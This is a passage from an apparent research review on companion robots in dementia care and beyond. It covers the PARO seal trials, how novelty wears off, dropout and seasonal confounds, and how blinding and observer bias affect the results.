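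Moyle and colleagues value the extra looking more highly, calling it a clinically relevant advantage of the robotics because most residents were otherwise sitting, wandering aimlessly, lying down or asleep. For someone who spends most afternoons like that, taking an interest in a seal may be worthwhile even without a smile. Facial expressions may also miss quiet interest in a person with advanced dementia. These are reasons to count engagement as a modest benefit in itself, but not as evidence that residents felt better.

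### What the week-15 films could show

Five weeks after the sessions ended, PARO's advantage in pleasure was gone, and Moyle and colleagues found little evidence that any benefit had lasted. But the films could hardly have shown a lasting benefit. Each score was the difference between two halves of the same half-hour, and by week 15 nobody brought in a seal for the second half. A resident who had become happier all day would have been happier in both halves and scored zero.

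The decline between weeks 1 and 10 is more informative, because residents had the seal in front of them each time. It suggests that PARO's effect on pleasure during a session wears off over repeated sessions. Only the staff ratings and sensor armbands could have detected whether the sessions made residents happier between visits.

### Agitation according to staff

Staff ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups. At week 10, the PARO group scored 3.91 points lower than the usual care group on a scale from 14 to 70, with an interval from 8.27 points lower to 0.46 higher. At week 15, the gap was 3.95 points, and the interval again just included zero. PARO's advantage over the toy was only one or two points.

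The null result is uncertain because many care staff did not fill in the form, or filled in only part of it, particularly at week 10. The paper gives average changes for just 209 of the 415 residents. The team filled gaps by carrying forward each resident's last recorded score.

Carrying scores forward can hide a real effect. Suppose agitation truly falls by six points more with PARO than without it, and staff return only half of the forms. Everyone without a form counts as unchanged, so the measured difference shrinks to three points. Moyle and colleagues call the method conservative and suggest that it may have concealed a difference between the groups. That is plausible, but the method is not always conservative. Dementia symptoms often get worse, so using old scores can also make the group with more missing forms look better than it is.

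The residents also had little room to improve. Their average baseline score was fairly low, at about 30, and the team had not selected people for agitation. The team had designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction, about seven or eight points, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement of three or four. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes a further analysis in which residents with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. It recommended using PARO only for low to moderate agitation.

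The positive result for agitation therefore comes only from the films. The ANZCTR entry, which the team submitted before enrolling anyone, lists the staff form as the measure of agitation and mood, and the films as the measure of engagement. Under that plan, the trial found more engagement with PARO and no proven effect on agitation.

### Steps and sleep

Staff forms rely on busy people to fill them in, so the team also tried sensors. In *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2018), residents wore an armband that recorded their steps, physical activity and sleep for 24 hours at baseline and in weeks 5, 10 and 15. The researchers hoped that less movement would indicate less restlessness.

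PARO made no difference to sleep, but the PARO group moved less. After ten weeks, their daytime steps had fallen by 269 more than the usual-care group's (*d* = 0.36), and their night-time steps by 65 more than the toy group's (*d* = 0.29). Some of these differences remained in week 15, when the films no longer showed any benefit.

Baseline differences could explain much of this. At baseline, the PARO group averaged 323 steps a day and the toy group 149. By week 10 they averaged 156 and 160, a convergence that regression to the mean would predict. The baseline average also had a standard deviation of 950 steps, so a few very active walkers probably influenced it heavily.

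The groups also differed in mobility, with about half of the usual-care group in the daytime analysis able to walk, compared with a third of the PARO group. Even a real reduction in steps might not be a benefit. Moyle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record what residents were doing, and that moving more is generally healthy.

The armband data were also incomplete. Only 42% of residents wore the armbands long enough for the daytime analysis, and 67% for the night-time analysis. Some residents took them off and lost them, and the armbands fitted small women badly. Wearable technology may therefore not solve the problem of biased ratings in dementia research.

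### Trials without a switched-off seal

Other trials of robot pets in care homes have reported wider benefits than Moyle's, but none of the trials below compared the robot with an inactive version of itself.

*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013) reports one of the best-known trials of PARO, the robot seal. Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care home to PARO sessions or to the home's normal activities. The sessions lasted an hour and took place twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly more in the PARO group.

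The control was stronger than no activity, because residents who did not see PARO could go on outings or join quizzes and discussions. But a caregiver ran the PARO sessions, and residents discussed the robot with one another, according to the trial's ANZCTR entry, *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life*. They may have become less lonely because they were talking to people in a small group. Caregivers could also use PARO to comfort residents in the PARO group outside the sessions, while upset residents in the control group got standard care.

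The entry also lists quality of life as the primary outcome and loneliness only as a secondary one, and the team registered the trial retrospectively. When a trial measures several outcomes and one is positive, it matters which one the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, a 2022 systematic review, reports that depression did not differ between the groups.

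Robinson and colleagues also observed residents with the home's own dog. Residents talked to and touched PARO more than the dog, and more of them joined in conversations about PARO. The researchers suggest that PARO may meet needs that a resident animal does not. But the dog already lived there and the robot was new, so novelty may explain some of the difference. The comparison also measured engagement, which in Moyle's trial was a poor guide to mood.

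In Norway, Jøranson and colleagues (2015) assigned ten nursing-home units, with 60 residents, to group sessions with PARO or to usual care. Nurses led the half-hour sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. The results seem to contradict the idea that the benefits end when the robot is taken away. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* reports no significant difference in depression when the sessions ended, but a significant one at week 25, about three months later. Over that time, average depression scores improved by 1.8 points in the PARO group and worsened by 2.4 in the control group. Agitation was also lower at week 25.

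A benefit could appear only after the treatment has stopped, perhaps because the nurses got to know the residents better and went on treating them differently. It could also be luck, since there were only five units in each arm and a change of staff in one unit could move the averages. Either way, the comparison with usual care cannot separate the effect of the seal from the effects of the nurses and the group.

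Two smaller trials had mostly null results. *Social robots in advanced dementia* reports on 101 nursing-home patients who had PARO, a humanoid robot called NAO, or neither. Quality of life and overall neuropsychiatric symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, although apathy did. Pu and colleagues (2020) tested PARO with 43 Australian residents who had dementia and chronic pain. According to *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, observers recorded less pain behaviour in the PARO group, and the residents used less as-needed medication. Staff ratings of pain did not differ significantly, and neither did agitation, anxiety or depression. As in Moyle's trial, direct observation found benefits that staff ratings did not.

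Joy for All pets, battery-powered cats and dogs that cost far less than PARO, would be a more realistic choice for many homes. Bradwell and colleagues published a trial of them in UK care homes in 2022. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (Nam and Park, 2024) lists the trial with 63 residents and 16 weeks of flexible use, and counts its overall effect as statistically significant, but mistakenly names the robot as PARO. The trial compared homes with and without the pets, so it cannot show whether the purring and barking helped. The obvious comparison for that would have been the same pets without batteries.

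### What the meta-analyses combine

Pooling these trials does not solve the problem, because most of them compare a robot with usual care. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, an overview of 16 systematic reviews published between 2017 and 2025, describes the comparator as "consistently usual care". The pooled estimates are therefore weak evidence of what the robotics add, just as those for animal visits are weak evidence of what the animal adds.

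Pooled estimates of PARO's effect on agitation have been similar, but not always statistically significant. Abbott and colleagues reviewed robot pets in care homes and found that PARO reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61). Residents and staff also described benefits for loneliness, depression and quality of life, but the pooled trials showed no significant effect on any of them. The questionnaires may have missed real benefits, or people may remember the delighted residents better than the indifferent ones.

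*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, gives the same estimate for agitation, 0.32, from four PARO trials with 484 people. But its confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.71, so the result is no longer significant. The true effect in a new trial could plausibly be anywhere between −0.26 and 0.89. Most of the weight comes from two trials with conflicting results. Moyle's trial found no significant difference on the staff form, while a smaller one by Petersen and colleagues found a clear benefit. Petersen's team used the RAID, which measures anxiety, and anxiety overlaps with agitation but is not the same thing.

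Nam and Park are more optimistic. They pooled 20 trials of robots in dementia care and found a small overall benefit (0.286) that was almost as large at follow-up (0.279). They conclude that PARO's effects last and that this could offset its high price.

The follow-up result looks less reliable when traced back to the trials. Moyle's trial appears three times in the list of 20, as if it were three separate studies. The three entries have 278, 275 and 122 participants, which together make up 675 of the stated total of 1,672. The first number matches the PARO and toy groups combined, the second matches PARO and usual care, and the third matches the PARO and toy residents who wore their armbands in the daytime. The 2026 meta-analysis avoided this repeated counting by leaving out a paper that reused Moyle's participants.

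Two of the seven entries behind the follow-up estimate also come from Moyle's trial, and two more are papers on Jøranson's trial, so four of the seven come from only two trials. One of the Moyle entries matches the armband paper, which Nam and Park classify as evidence on social participation. The estimate therefore apparently counts residents walking less as a lasting benefit for social participation. Nam and Park also mark the 2017 paper as having no follow-up results, although its week-15 results led Moyle and colleagues to doubt that the benefits last.

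### Would a larger dose have lasted longer?

Moyle and colleagues reply that their residents may have had too little time with the seal, and that longer and more frequent sessions might have had a different effect, especially over time. Their schedule, based on a pilot study, was thirty 15-minute sessions over ten weeks, or seven and a half hours in total.

Some evidence suggests that more time with PARO helps. Robinson's residents had up to 24 hours with it and Jøranson's had 12, and both trials found benefits that Moyle's did not. But both trials also held the sessions in groups with a leader, so the extra hours may not explain the benefits. Nam and Park found no relationship between the size of the benefit and the length, duration or frequency of sessions, but their analysis counted the same trials repeatedly, so it is a weak test.

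The cleanest test would give everyone the same robot and vary only how much time they spend with it. Inoue and colleagues did this in the Japanese trial described earlier, with mixed results. But the trial had no group without PARO, because the team thought many studies already supported its effectiveness. Even a clear advantage for three sessions a week over one would therefore not have shown how much either schedule achieved. The trial also lasted only a month and had no follow-up.

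Moyle's own results raise a problem for the reply, because residents' pleasure in the seal declined over ten weeks even though they received it at a steady rate. More sessions might have produced a lasting benefit, but they might equally have made the seal familiar sooner. If PARO works only while it is on someone's lap, more sessions would give residents more quarter-hours of pleasure, which have their own value, but no lasting change.

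*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) registers a newer trial that uses Moyle's basic design with a different robot. One group in long-term care has a LOVOT robot that moves around and starts interactions, another has the same robot sitting still, and a third has regular activities without a robot. The outcomes include loneliness and depression, which Moyle's trial did not measure directly. Unlike a disabled PARO, though, the still robot responds to touch. If the two robots do equally well, that could mean that a machine's responses add nothing, or that responding to touch is enough.

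## How quickly does the novelty of a robot wear off?

The residents in Moyle's trial enjoyed PARO less after ten weeks than after one, although they spent at most 45 minutes a week with it. Other robots have bored people within minutes, and a few have grown more popular over several months. Most of the evidence comes from field studies, in which researchers leave a robot in a school, an office or a home and watch what people do with it. These studies usually have no comparison group and measure engagement or opinions more often than health, so they can show how interest in a robot changes but rarely whether the robot helps anyone.

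### Classrooms, corridors and living rooms

In an early trial, two humanoid robots spent two weeks in a corridor of a Japanese elementary school. Children crowded around them at first but interacted with them less and less, especially in the second week. Kanda, Sato and colleagues designed a robot, Robovie, to hold children's interest for longer. It read radio tags so that it could call children by name, adapted its behaviour to each child, and told personal things to the children who had known it longest. *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (2007) reports that Robovie kept interacting with many of the children for the whole two months.

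Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) describe the same trial less favourably in *Robots in the Wild*, writing that the children were excited at first but played with Robovie less often as the weeks passed. Both accounts could be right, because most of a class can keep some contact with a robot while playing with it much less. The trial had no second classroom where Robovie didn't know names or share secrets, so it is unclear whether those features slowed the decline.

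Sung and colleagues also mention a large guide robot in a hallway that people began to ignore after a few days. *Design of an office guide robot for social interaction studies* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) describes that robot and a test of how it should make way for people in a corridor. The test covered almost seven hours of operation and 64 encounters, so it is weak evidence about fading interest. Henrik Christensen worked on both papers, so the remark may come from his own observations. Even so, someone who walks past a robot without looking may just have learned that it will not get in the way.

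Sung and colleagues' own study is more informative. They gave Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each home before delivery, at delivery, and two weeks, two months and six months later. At two weeks, most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of activities, and at six months hardly any did. One household went from ticking ten of the eleven activities to ticking none, not even cleaning. Use changed little between two and six months, so the team recommends that studies last at least two months.

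A vacuum cleaner is a poor model for a companion, but because it has an obvious job, the study can distinguish losing interest in a machine from no longer using it. One participant said she no longer kept track of how she used her Roomba, just as she didn't think about how she used her refrigerator. Losing people's attention may be a bigger problem for a companion, because its purpose depends mostly on people noticing it.

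People's ratings of a robot can also recover after an initial fall, as de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk found in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016). They placed 70 Karotz robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Karotz is a 30-centimetre rabbit with movable ears, and it read out the news and weather, played the radio and said random phrases.

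### Habituation and mere exposure

Habituation and the mere-exposure effect could explain why interest falls in one study and opinions rise in another. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a clock's ticking. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like a new thing more as it becomes familiar, and de Graaf and colleagues say that it fits the later rise in their ratings.

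Habituation and mere exposure can act on the same robot at the same time. People can tire of its jokes while finding the machine itself less strange. Which process appears stronger can depend on the measure, because habituation should mainly affect how much people look at and play with a robot, and mere exposure should mainly affect how much they say they like it.

The most detailed evidence on habituation comes from Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*. They put QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid robot from Sony, in a room of children aged 18 to 24 months at a university nursery in San Diego. It spent 45 sessions there over five months, and a human operator occasionally sent it commands. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 sessions and turned a dial to rate the quality of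 the interaction.

The robot used its full range of behaviour for 27 sessions, and the ratings rose. The researchers then limited it to interesting but predictable behaviour for 15 sessions, and the ratings fell sharply. When they restored the full range for the last three sessions, the ratings recovered. The fall was probably a response to repetition, because restoring the robot's behaviour should not have helped if the children had merely grown tired of having a robot around. However, the evidence for the recovery comes from only three sessions.

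In six of the predictable sessions, the robot danced to the same song 20 times in half an hour. The ratings fell along a roughly exponential curve, with their excess over the level they were approaching shrinking by nearly two thirds about every 3.5 minutes. An expensive choreographed dance fared no better than a simple one in which the robot responded to movement around it.

Exposure alone may not explain the rise in the first 27 sessions, because the robot also changed. From the eleventh session it giggled whenever a child touched its head, and Tanaka and colleagues think this was a breakthrough because it showed the children that the robot responded to them. The room also contained an immobile toy robot that looked like QRIO. Children hugged the toy often in the early sessions and much less later, while they hugged QRIO more. This resembles the comparison between a working PARO and a disabled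 one, except that the children had both robots at once. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the early hugs for the toy were meant for QRIO.

### A model of fading

A simple equation can separate the part of an effect that fades from the part that stays:

**effect at time *t* = *L* + *N* × exp(−*t*/*τ*)**

*L* is the lasting effect, *N* is the extra effect of novelty on the first day, and *τ* (tau) is the time scale on which that extra effect fades. After one *τ*, 37% of the extra effect remains, and after three, 5%.

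Suppose a companion robot has a lasting effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a novelty effect of 0.45 and a *τ* of two weeks. These numbers are invented. The effect is then

- week 1: 0.05 + 0.45 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.32
- week 4: 0.05 + 0.45 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.11
- week 12: 0.05 + 0.45 × exp(−6) ≈ 0.05

A one-week trial would find an effect more than six times the lasting one. A 12-week trial would measure almost only the lasting effect, but would need many more people to detect it. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, a trial needs about 150 people per group for an effect of 0.32 and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05.

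Two early measurements can't establish a robot's lasting effect, though they are better than one. The three hypothetical robots below have nearly the same effects at weeks 1 and 4.

| Lasting effect *L* | Novelty *N* | Time scale *τ* | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.8 weeks | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 2 weeks | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 1 week | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

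A researcher who stopped at week 4 could not tell a robot that ends up useless from one with a small permanent benefit. The equation has three unknowns, so estimating them takes at least three measurements, and in practice more because real scores are noisy. At least one should come after the curve has gone flat.

Responses to real robots need not follow this curve. The fall in pleasure with PARO between weeks 1 and 10 was closer to a straight line. The curve cannot fit the ratings in de Graaf's study, because it never turns upwards. Modelling the mere-exposure effect would require another term that starts at zero and grows.

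*τ* also varies from case to case. It was a few minutes for a dance on repeat, while the Roomba owners took about two months to settle into a routine. Hours of contact may matter more than the number of weeks that pass. Tanaka and colleagues describe a "10-h barrier", meaning that people typically lose interest in a commercial robot before they have spent ten hours with it. The idea came out of a workshop discussion in 2004, so it is a rule of thumb. If it is roughly right, a robot used for an hour a day could lose its appeal in under two weeks, and one that visits for half an hour a week could keep it for months.

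### How long is "long-term"?

*Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 120 studies from 2003 to 2023 in which people met the same robot repeatedly, in education, entertainment, physical and mental health and other areas. The abstract defines a long-term study as one with "more than three sessions across 3 consecutive days", though the review includes some with exactly three. The reviewers chose a low threshold to include as much of the field as possible. But a study of the invented robot above that ended on day three would measure an effect of 0.41, about eight times the lasting one.

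Most of the studies ran for longer than that. The average length was 48 days, and the range was 3 to 570 days. But short studies have become more common. Among those that gave their length, 5 of 23 from the first decade lasted less than a month, compared with 48 of 89 from the second. Many of the shortest studies tested whether people could use a robot or what they thought of it, and a few days may be enough for that.

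Time spent with the robot is a stricter standard. Participants spent an average of about nine hours with the robot in the 79 studies where the reviewers could find or estimate the time. A few very long studies, including one of 120 hours, raise that average, so the typical figure must be much lower. Many long-term studies therefore end before participants reach the ten-hour barrier.

Few of the researchers checked whether novelty had worn off in their own study, and the estimates the reviewers cite do not agree. One team argued that novelty is unlikely to fade in less than three weeks and ran its study for 21 days. Another saw people's attachment to a small home robot, Vector, decline after two weeks of a 30-week study. A third found no sign of a novelty effect over five weekly sessions with a robot that taught mindfulness. The reviewers point out that there may have been no novelty effect,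 or that five sessions may have been too few for it to fade. The second explanation is at least as likely, because one session a week for five weeks is very little contact.

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of a consumer robot in the homes of autistic children, points out that short studies miss dependency and changes in household habits as well as habituation. A longer trial can therefore reveal harms and give a more sober estimate of the benefit.

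### What can imitate fading, or hide it

A curve can fall for reasons other than novelty wearing off, and it can stay flat even when the effect has not lasted. The most misleading problem is dropout, because people who are bored with a robot tend to stop using it and then stop answering questions about it, so the remaining answers come mostly from enthusiasts.

Suppose 100 people receive a robot. After a month, 40 of them are 3 points less lonely because of it and the other 60 have gained nothing, so the average benefit is 1.2 points. By the sixth month, the benefit for the 40 has halved to 1.5 points, and 45 of the other 60 have stopped using the robot and answering the questionnaires. Among the 55 people still answering, the average benefit is 1.1 points. The researchers would conclude that the benefit had barely faded, when the true average for all 100 had fallen to 0.6 points.

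Dropout could also explain part of the later rise in de Graaf's study. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology in domestic environments* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) reports 97 interviews with 21 participants and says that some of them stopped using the robot before the end. Six rounds with all 21 would have produced 126 interviews. If the least satisfied left first, average ratings could have risen without anyone changing their mind. Mere exposure remains a reasonable explanation, but telling the two explanations apart would require ratings from the same people over time, including those who left.

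A beginner may get little out of a robot until they know what it can do, so the benefit of learning can cover up the loss of novelty. Learning can also look like boredom. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a conversational companion for 14 days, and their typed messages got about 4% shorter each day, or more than 40% over the fortnight. But they used it just as often and rated it slightly more helpful in the second week (5.14) than in the first (4.94), so they had apparently learned how much they needed to say.

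Breakdowns reduce use, which looks like boredom in the usage figures. The Roomba owners reported more technical problems in the later months, and one was so frustrated that she accused the team of giving people robots "preprogrammed to fail". Seasons matter as well. One Roomba household hardly used the robot until the fifth month, when they took it to their holiday cottage. Loneliness may get worse in winter with or without a robot, so a robot that arrives in October could seem to stop helping by January.

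Repeated questionnaires can change the answers too. People remember what they said last time, get tired of the form, or begin to feel they ought to be using the robot. Sung and colleagues met households that had barely run their Roomba and felt guilty about it. When asked why, one talked about how often they should have used it. Behaviour can contradict surveys even in a short study. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* (2024) describes a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket. The behavioural data suggested a very different conclusion from the surveys, and many of the people who interacted with the robot had no intention of buying wine.

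### Separating novelty from everything else

Researchers can subtract the control group's change at each follow-up if they measure both groups on the same dates with the same questions. Suppose the average loneliness score in a robot group falls from 50 to 44 in two weeks and is back up to 49 after four months. If the control group's score went from 50 to 49 and then to 54 as winter set in, the robot group was 5 points better off both times, so the benefit held steady even though the robot group's own score rose. The same subtraction corrects for people's growing familiarity with the questionnaire, provided that both groups answer it equally often.

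A control group that receives no robot can't correct for breakdowns or for learning to use the device, because those happen only to people who have one. Researchers need to record faults, repair them quickly and note when people discover new functions. Starting participants at different times of year also helps. On any given date, some will be new to the robot and others will have had it for months, so comparing them separates the effect of time with the robot from the effect of the season.

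To correct for dropout, trials need to keep measuring the people who quit. A participant can return a robot and still answer questions about loneliness three months later, so an intention-to-treat analysis can include them. In the example above, this would have given the correct average of 0.6 instead of 1.1. Trials should follow up just as persistently in the control group, where people may leave for other reasons, such as disappointment at not getting a robot.

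In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017), De Graaf's team used questionnaires and interviews to ask some of the people who had refused or abandoned the 70 home robots why they had done so. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, and useful to keep them. This agrees with the experience of the Roomba owners. But a trial of a companion needs to measure whether people who stopped using it are lonelier, as well as ask them why they stopped.

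### Can personalisation slow the decline?

In the model, a robot that adapts to its user could do better by having a larger lasting effect, by losing its novelty more slowly, or by adding new novelty as the old wears off. All three would keep people using it for longer, but only the first would be a durable benefit. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) notes that, across several kinds of technology, novelty effects are strongest just after people receive a device or after someone modifies it. A software update halfway through a trial could therefore renew a robot's novelty and make its effect appear to last.

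The evidence that personalisation sustains interest is encouraging but indirect. *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care* (Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) reviews personalisation in human–robot interaction (HRI) for older adults. In one study, people lived for up to six months with a small robot called RoBoHoN, whose content matched their interests. They continued to accept it and became more attached to it. In another, older people had a robot called Jibo, which did not adapt to them, for up to a year. They used it less as the months went by, although its social features stayed popular for longer than the rest.

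Those studies used different robots with different people, so the contrast could have many causes. What the robot does may matter as much as whether it adapts. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a family described as fairly representative used its robot less as the novelty wore off, but kept up the main activities better than the jokes and dances.

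Recent robots can also remember earlier conversations. In *M2HRI* (2026), long-term memory made robots that run on large language models much better at recalling facts and recognising users' preferences, but improved the naturalness of the conversation less. These are improvements in the robot's abilities, and people could still tire of it.

Memory is also hard to get right outside a laboratory. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) tested a talking coffee robot in a university building for 12 days, during which 108 customers placed 148 orders. The robot recognised returning customers by the email address they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to identify people from video afterwards. The researchers note that few field studies follow the same individuals across repeated encounters, and that much of the research predates robots with modern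 language models. Estimates based on robots that repeat a few stock phrases may therefore overstate how quickly people tire of one that can hold a conversation.

Personalisation is least developed for the people who receive robots like PARO. Valentine and colleagues cite a review of 14 randomised trials in long-term care, none of which personalised the robot. They found no published system that keeps adapting as a person's dementia progresses, although their memory, speech and preferences may change a great deal within a year.

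Researchers could test personalisation directly by giving everyone the same robot, switching personalisation on for a random half, and following both groups for months after the early excitement has gone. New content needs a separate test. Tanaka and colleagues note that some earlier robots held people's interest by telling stories that changed over time, which made it unclear whether the robots added anything to the stories. A fair comparison group would hear the same stories through a loudspeaker.

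## What happens when staff, raters and users know who received what?

People who heard a robot's stories through a loudspeaker would know that they had no robot, and so would the staff around them. That knowledge can change how people feel, how staff treat them and how raters score them. Researchers try to prevent this by blinding, or masking, which means keeping people from knowing who received what. Calling a trial blinded is of little use unless its report says who was blinded, which could be the users, the people delivering the intervention, the people rating the outcomes or the data analysts.

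| Group | Therapy animal | Social robot | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Everyone can see the animal | Everyone can see the robot, but users need not know that other people's robots do more or less | Users know they have a chatbot, but need not know which version |
| People who deliver it | The handler always knows | Staff usually notice whether the robot moves | Software can assign the version, so nobody has to know |
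| Outcome raters | Possible while the animal is out of sight | Possible while the robot is out of sight | Possible for interviews, but users mostly rate themselves |
| Analysts | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Trials can partly blind users to who received what. Residents with the disabled PARO could see that it didn't move, which may have lowered their hopes, but they were unlikely to know that other homes had a working one. AI companions offer the best opportunity for blinding, because a company can switch off one feature, such as memory, for a random half of its users without telling them which half they are in. Users can't be blinded this way if the comparison group has no chatbot.

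Blinding raters helps less when people rate themselves, as they usually do for loneliness. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. In 44 of them, the researchers reported that outcome assessors did not know who had received what, but in 22 of those, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients or parents answered themselves. Blinding the person who hands over the form may stop them from encouraging a particular answer, but the person answering still knows which treatment was given.

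Analysts are easy to blind in any of these trials. A colleague replaces the group names with A and B, and the analyst decides how to handle missing answers and odd scores before learning which is which. Usage logs have to stay in a separate file, because only people with a chatbot have any. Almost nothing is known about whether blinding analysts makes much difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) found 47 studies of the effects of blinding, but only one had data on statisticians. That study showed no clear effect, and the result was very uncertain.

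### How knowledge turns into bias

A care worker filling in an agitation form has to decide whether a resident who walked up and down the corridor was restless or just out for a walk. A worker who has seen that resident cuddling a robot seal three times a week, and hopes the seal works, is more likely to decide it was just a walk. This is observer bias, and it can happen without dishonesty. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* that conscientious raters may also overcompensate and score the new treatment too harshly.

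Staff may also treat residents differently when a robot is there. One worker may sit down to chat about the seal, and another may take the chance to help someone else. Either way, the resident's day has changed, so even a perfectly blinded rater would record a real difference, which the researchers might wrongly credit to the robotics. This is called performance bias. Pitre and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how much staff can vary the rest of a person's care and how much that care affects the outcome. Both are greater in a care home than in most drug trials, since staff decide every day who gets a conversation, an outing or a sedative.

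When users know what they received, their expectations can change how they feel. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and change only their answers, which is called a demand effect. The two are hard to tell apart. Participants can easily guess the hypothesis of a study that asks how lonely they are, gives them a companion for two weeks and then asks again. In New York's ElliQ programme, the robot itself asked the questions, which probably made criticism harder.

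A review cited in *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) found that when participants know their group, people in the control group drop out more often than treated people, a difference that is uncommon in well-blinded trials. If the most disappointed people leave, the control group's results look better than they should.

Researchers can be biased by their attachment to a treatment, perhaps because they invented it, sell it or have built a career on it. This bias, called researcher allegiance, can affect a trial before anyone scores an outcome. For example, a team may choose a weak comparison or pass on its enthusiasm when training staff. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper mentioned earlier that lists a range of benefits from the robot. He also lent five PAROs to Moyle and colleagues, but a loan is a much weaker tie than authorship, and Australia's National Health and Medical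 Research Council funded that trial. Its finding that the robot was no better than a toy at improving mood does not suggest favouritism. The ties can be closer with AI companions, because a company testing its own product may also control the usage data and the design of the comparison program.

### What "masked" meant in the PARO trial

Moyle and colleagues describe their trial as single-blind, and the ANZCTR entry lists the people assessing outcomes and analysing data as masked. In practice, each research assistant who collected or coded data worked with only one of the three groups, in a separate location from the others. An assistant who saw only films of the disabled seal might never learn that another group had a working one, and would then have no reason to favour either.

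But the coders could see the seal while they timed how residents engaged with it, so they could easily guess that the half of each film with the seal was supposed to go better. The films of the usual-care group had no such cue. Any resulting bias would favour both kinds of seal over usual care, and would affect the comparison between PARO and the toy much less. The trial's only positive result for agitation, PARO's advantage over usual care in these films, is therefore open to this bias.

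Assigning each coder to a single group can also bias the comparison. If the person coding the PARO films counts a faint smile as pleasure and the person coding the usual-care films does not, the PARO residents will look happier. Randomising the care homes cannot remove that difference. Subtracting the score for the first half of each film from the score for the second removes some of it, since a generous coder is generous in both halves, but it can't remove a tendency to see more smiles when the robot seal is visible.

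Moyle and colleagues report very high agreement between coders, with a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But two coders who both expect the seal to work can agree with each other because they share the same bias. The trial with the largest observer bias in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review used a scale for facial wrinkles with a reported agreement of 0.87.

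The care staff who filled in the agitation forms did not know which group their home was in until just before the sessions began. After that, staff in the seal groups could see a seal arriving three afternoons a week, so they were not masked assessors, as they had been described. Yet the scores they gave showed no significant benefit. If hope had strongly influenced their ratings, PARO should have done well on this form. Perhaps they expected little from it, or the missing forms hid the effect.

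### Do unblinded raters exaggerate?

The most direct way to measure observer bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded rater score the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed 16 randomised trials, with 2,854 patients, that did this using rating scales. The average treatment effect was 0.34 standard deviations in the blinded raters' scores and 0.23 larger in the unblinded raters' scores, an exaggeration of 68%. In the main analysis of the films, PARO's advantages over usual care were smaller than 0.23 standard deviations, so a bias of average size could account for them.

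The gap between unblinded and blinded scores was widest in a trial of two wrinkle fillers. The effect was 1.57 when the investigators who had treated the patients inspected their faces, and 0.47 when three others judged photographs without knowing who had received which filler.

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which included 1,153 trials in total. They calculated a ratio of odds ratios by dividing the treatment's odds ratio in the unblinded trials by its odds ratio in the blinded ones. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better without blinding. When raters made subjective judgements, the ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Exaggeration of the treatment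 effect did not clearly increase as the judgements became more subjective.

The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations. Multiplying the natural logarithm of a ratio by −0.55 converts the ratio to this scale, so a ratio of 0.82 becomes an exaggeration of about 0.11. Negative numbers mean the treatment looked worse without blinding.

| Source | Comparison | Exaggeration without blinding (95% interval) |
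|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two raters, same patients, rating scales | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two raters, same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Raters in different trials, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Raters in different trials, all subjective outcomes | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
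| Moustgaard and colleagues | Raters in different trials, rating scales | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.22) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Patients rating themselves in different trials | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.27) |

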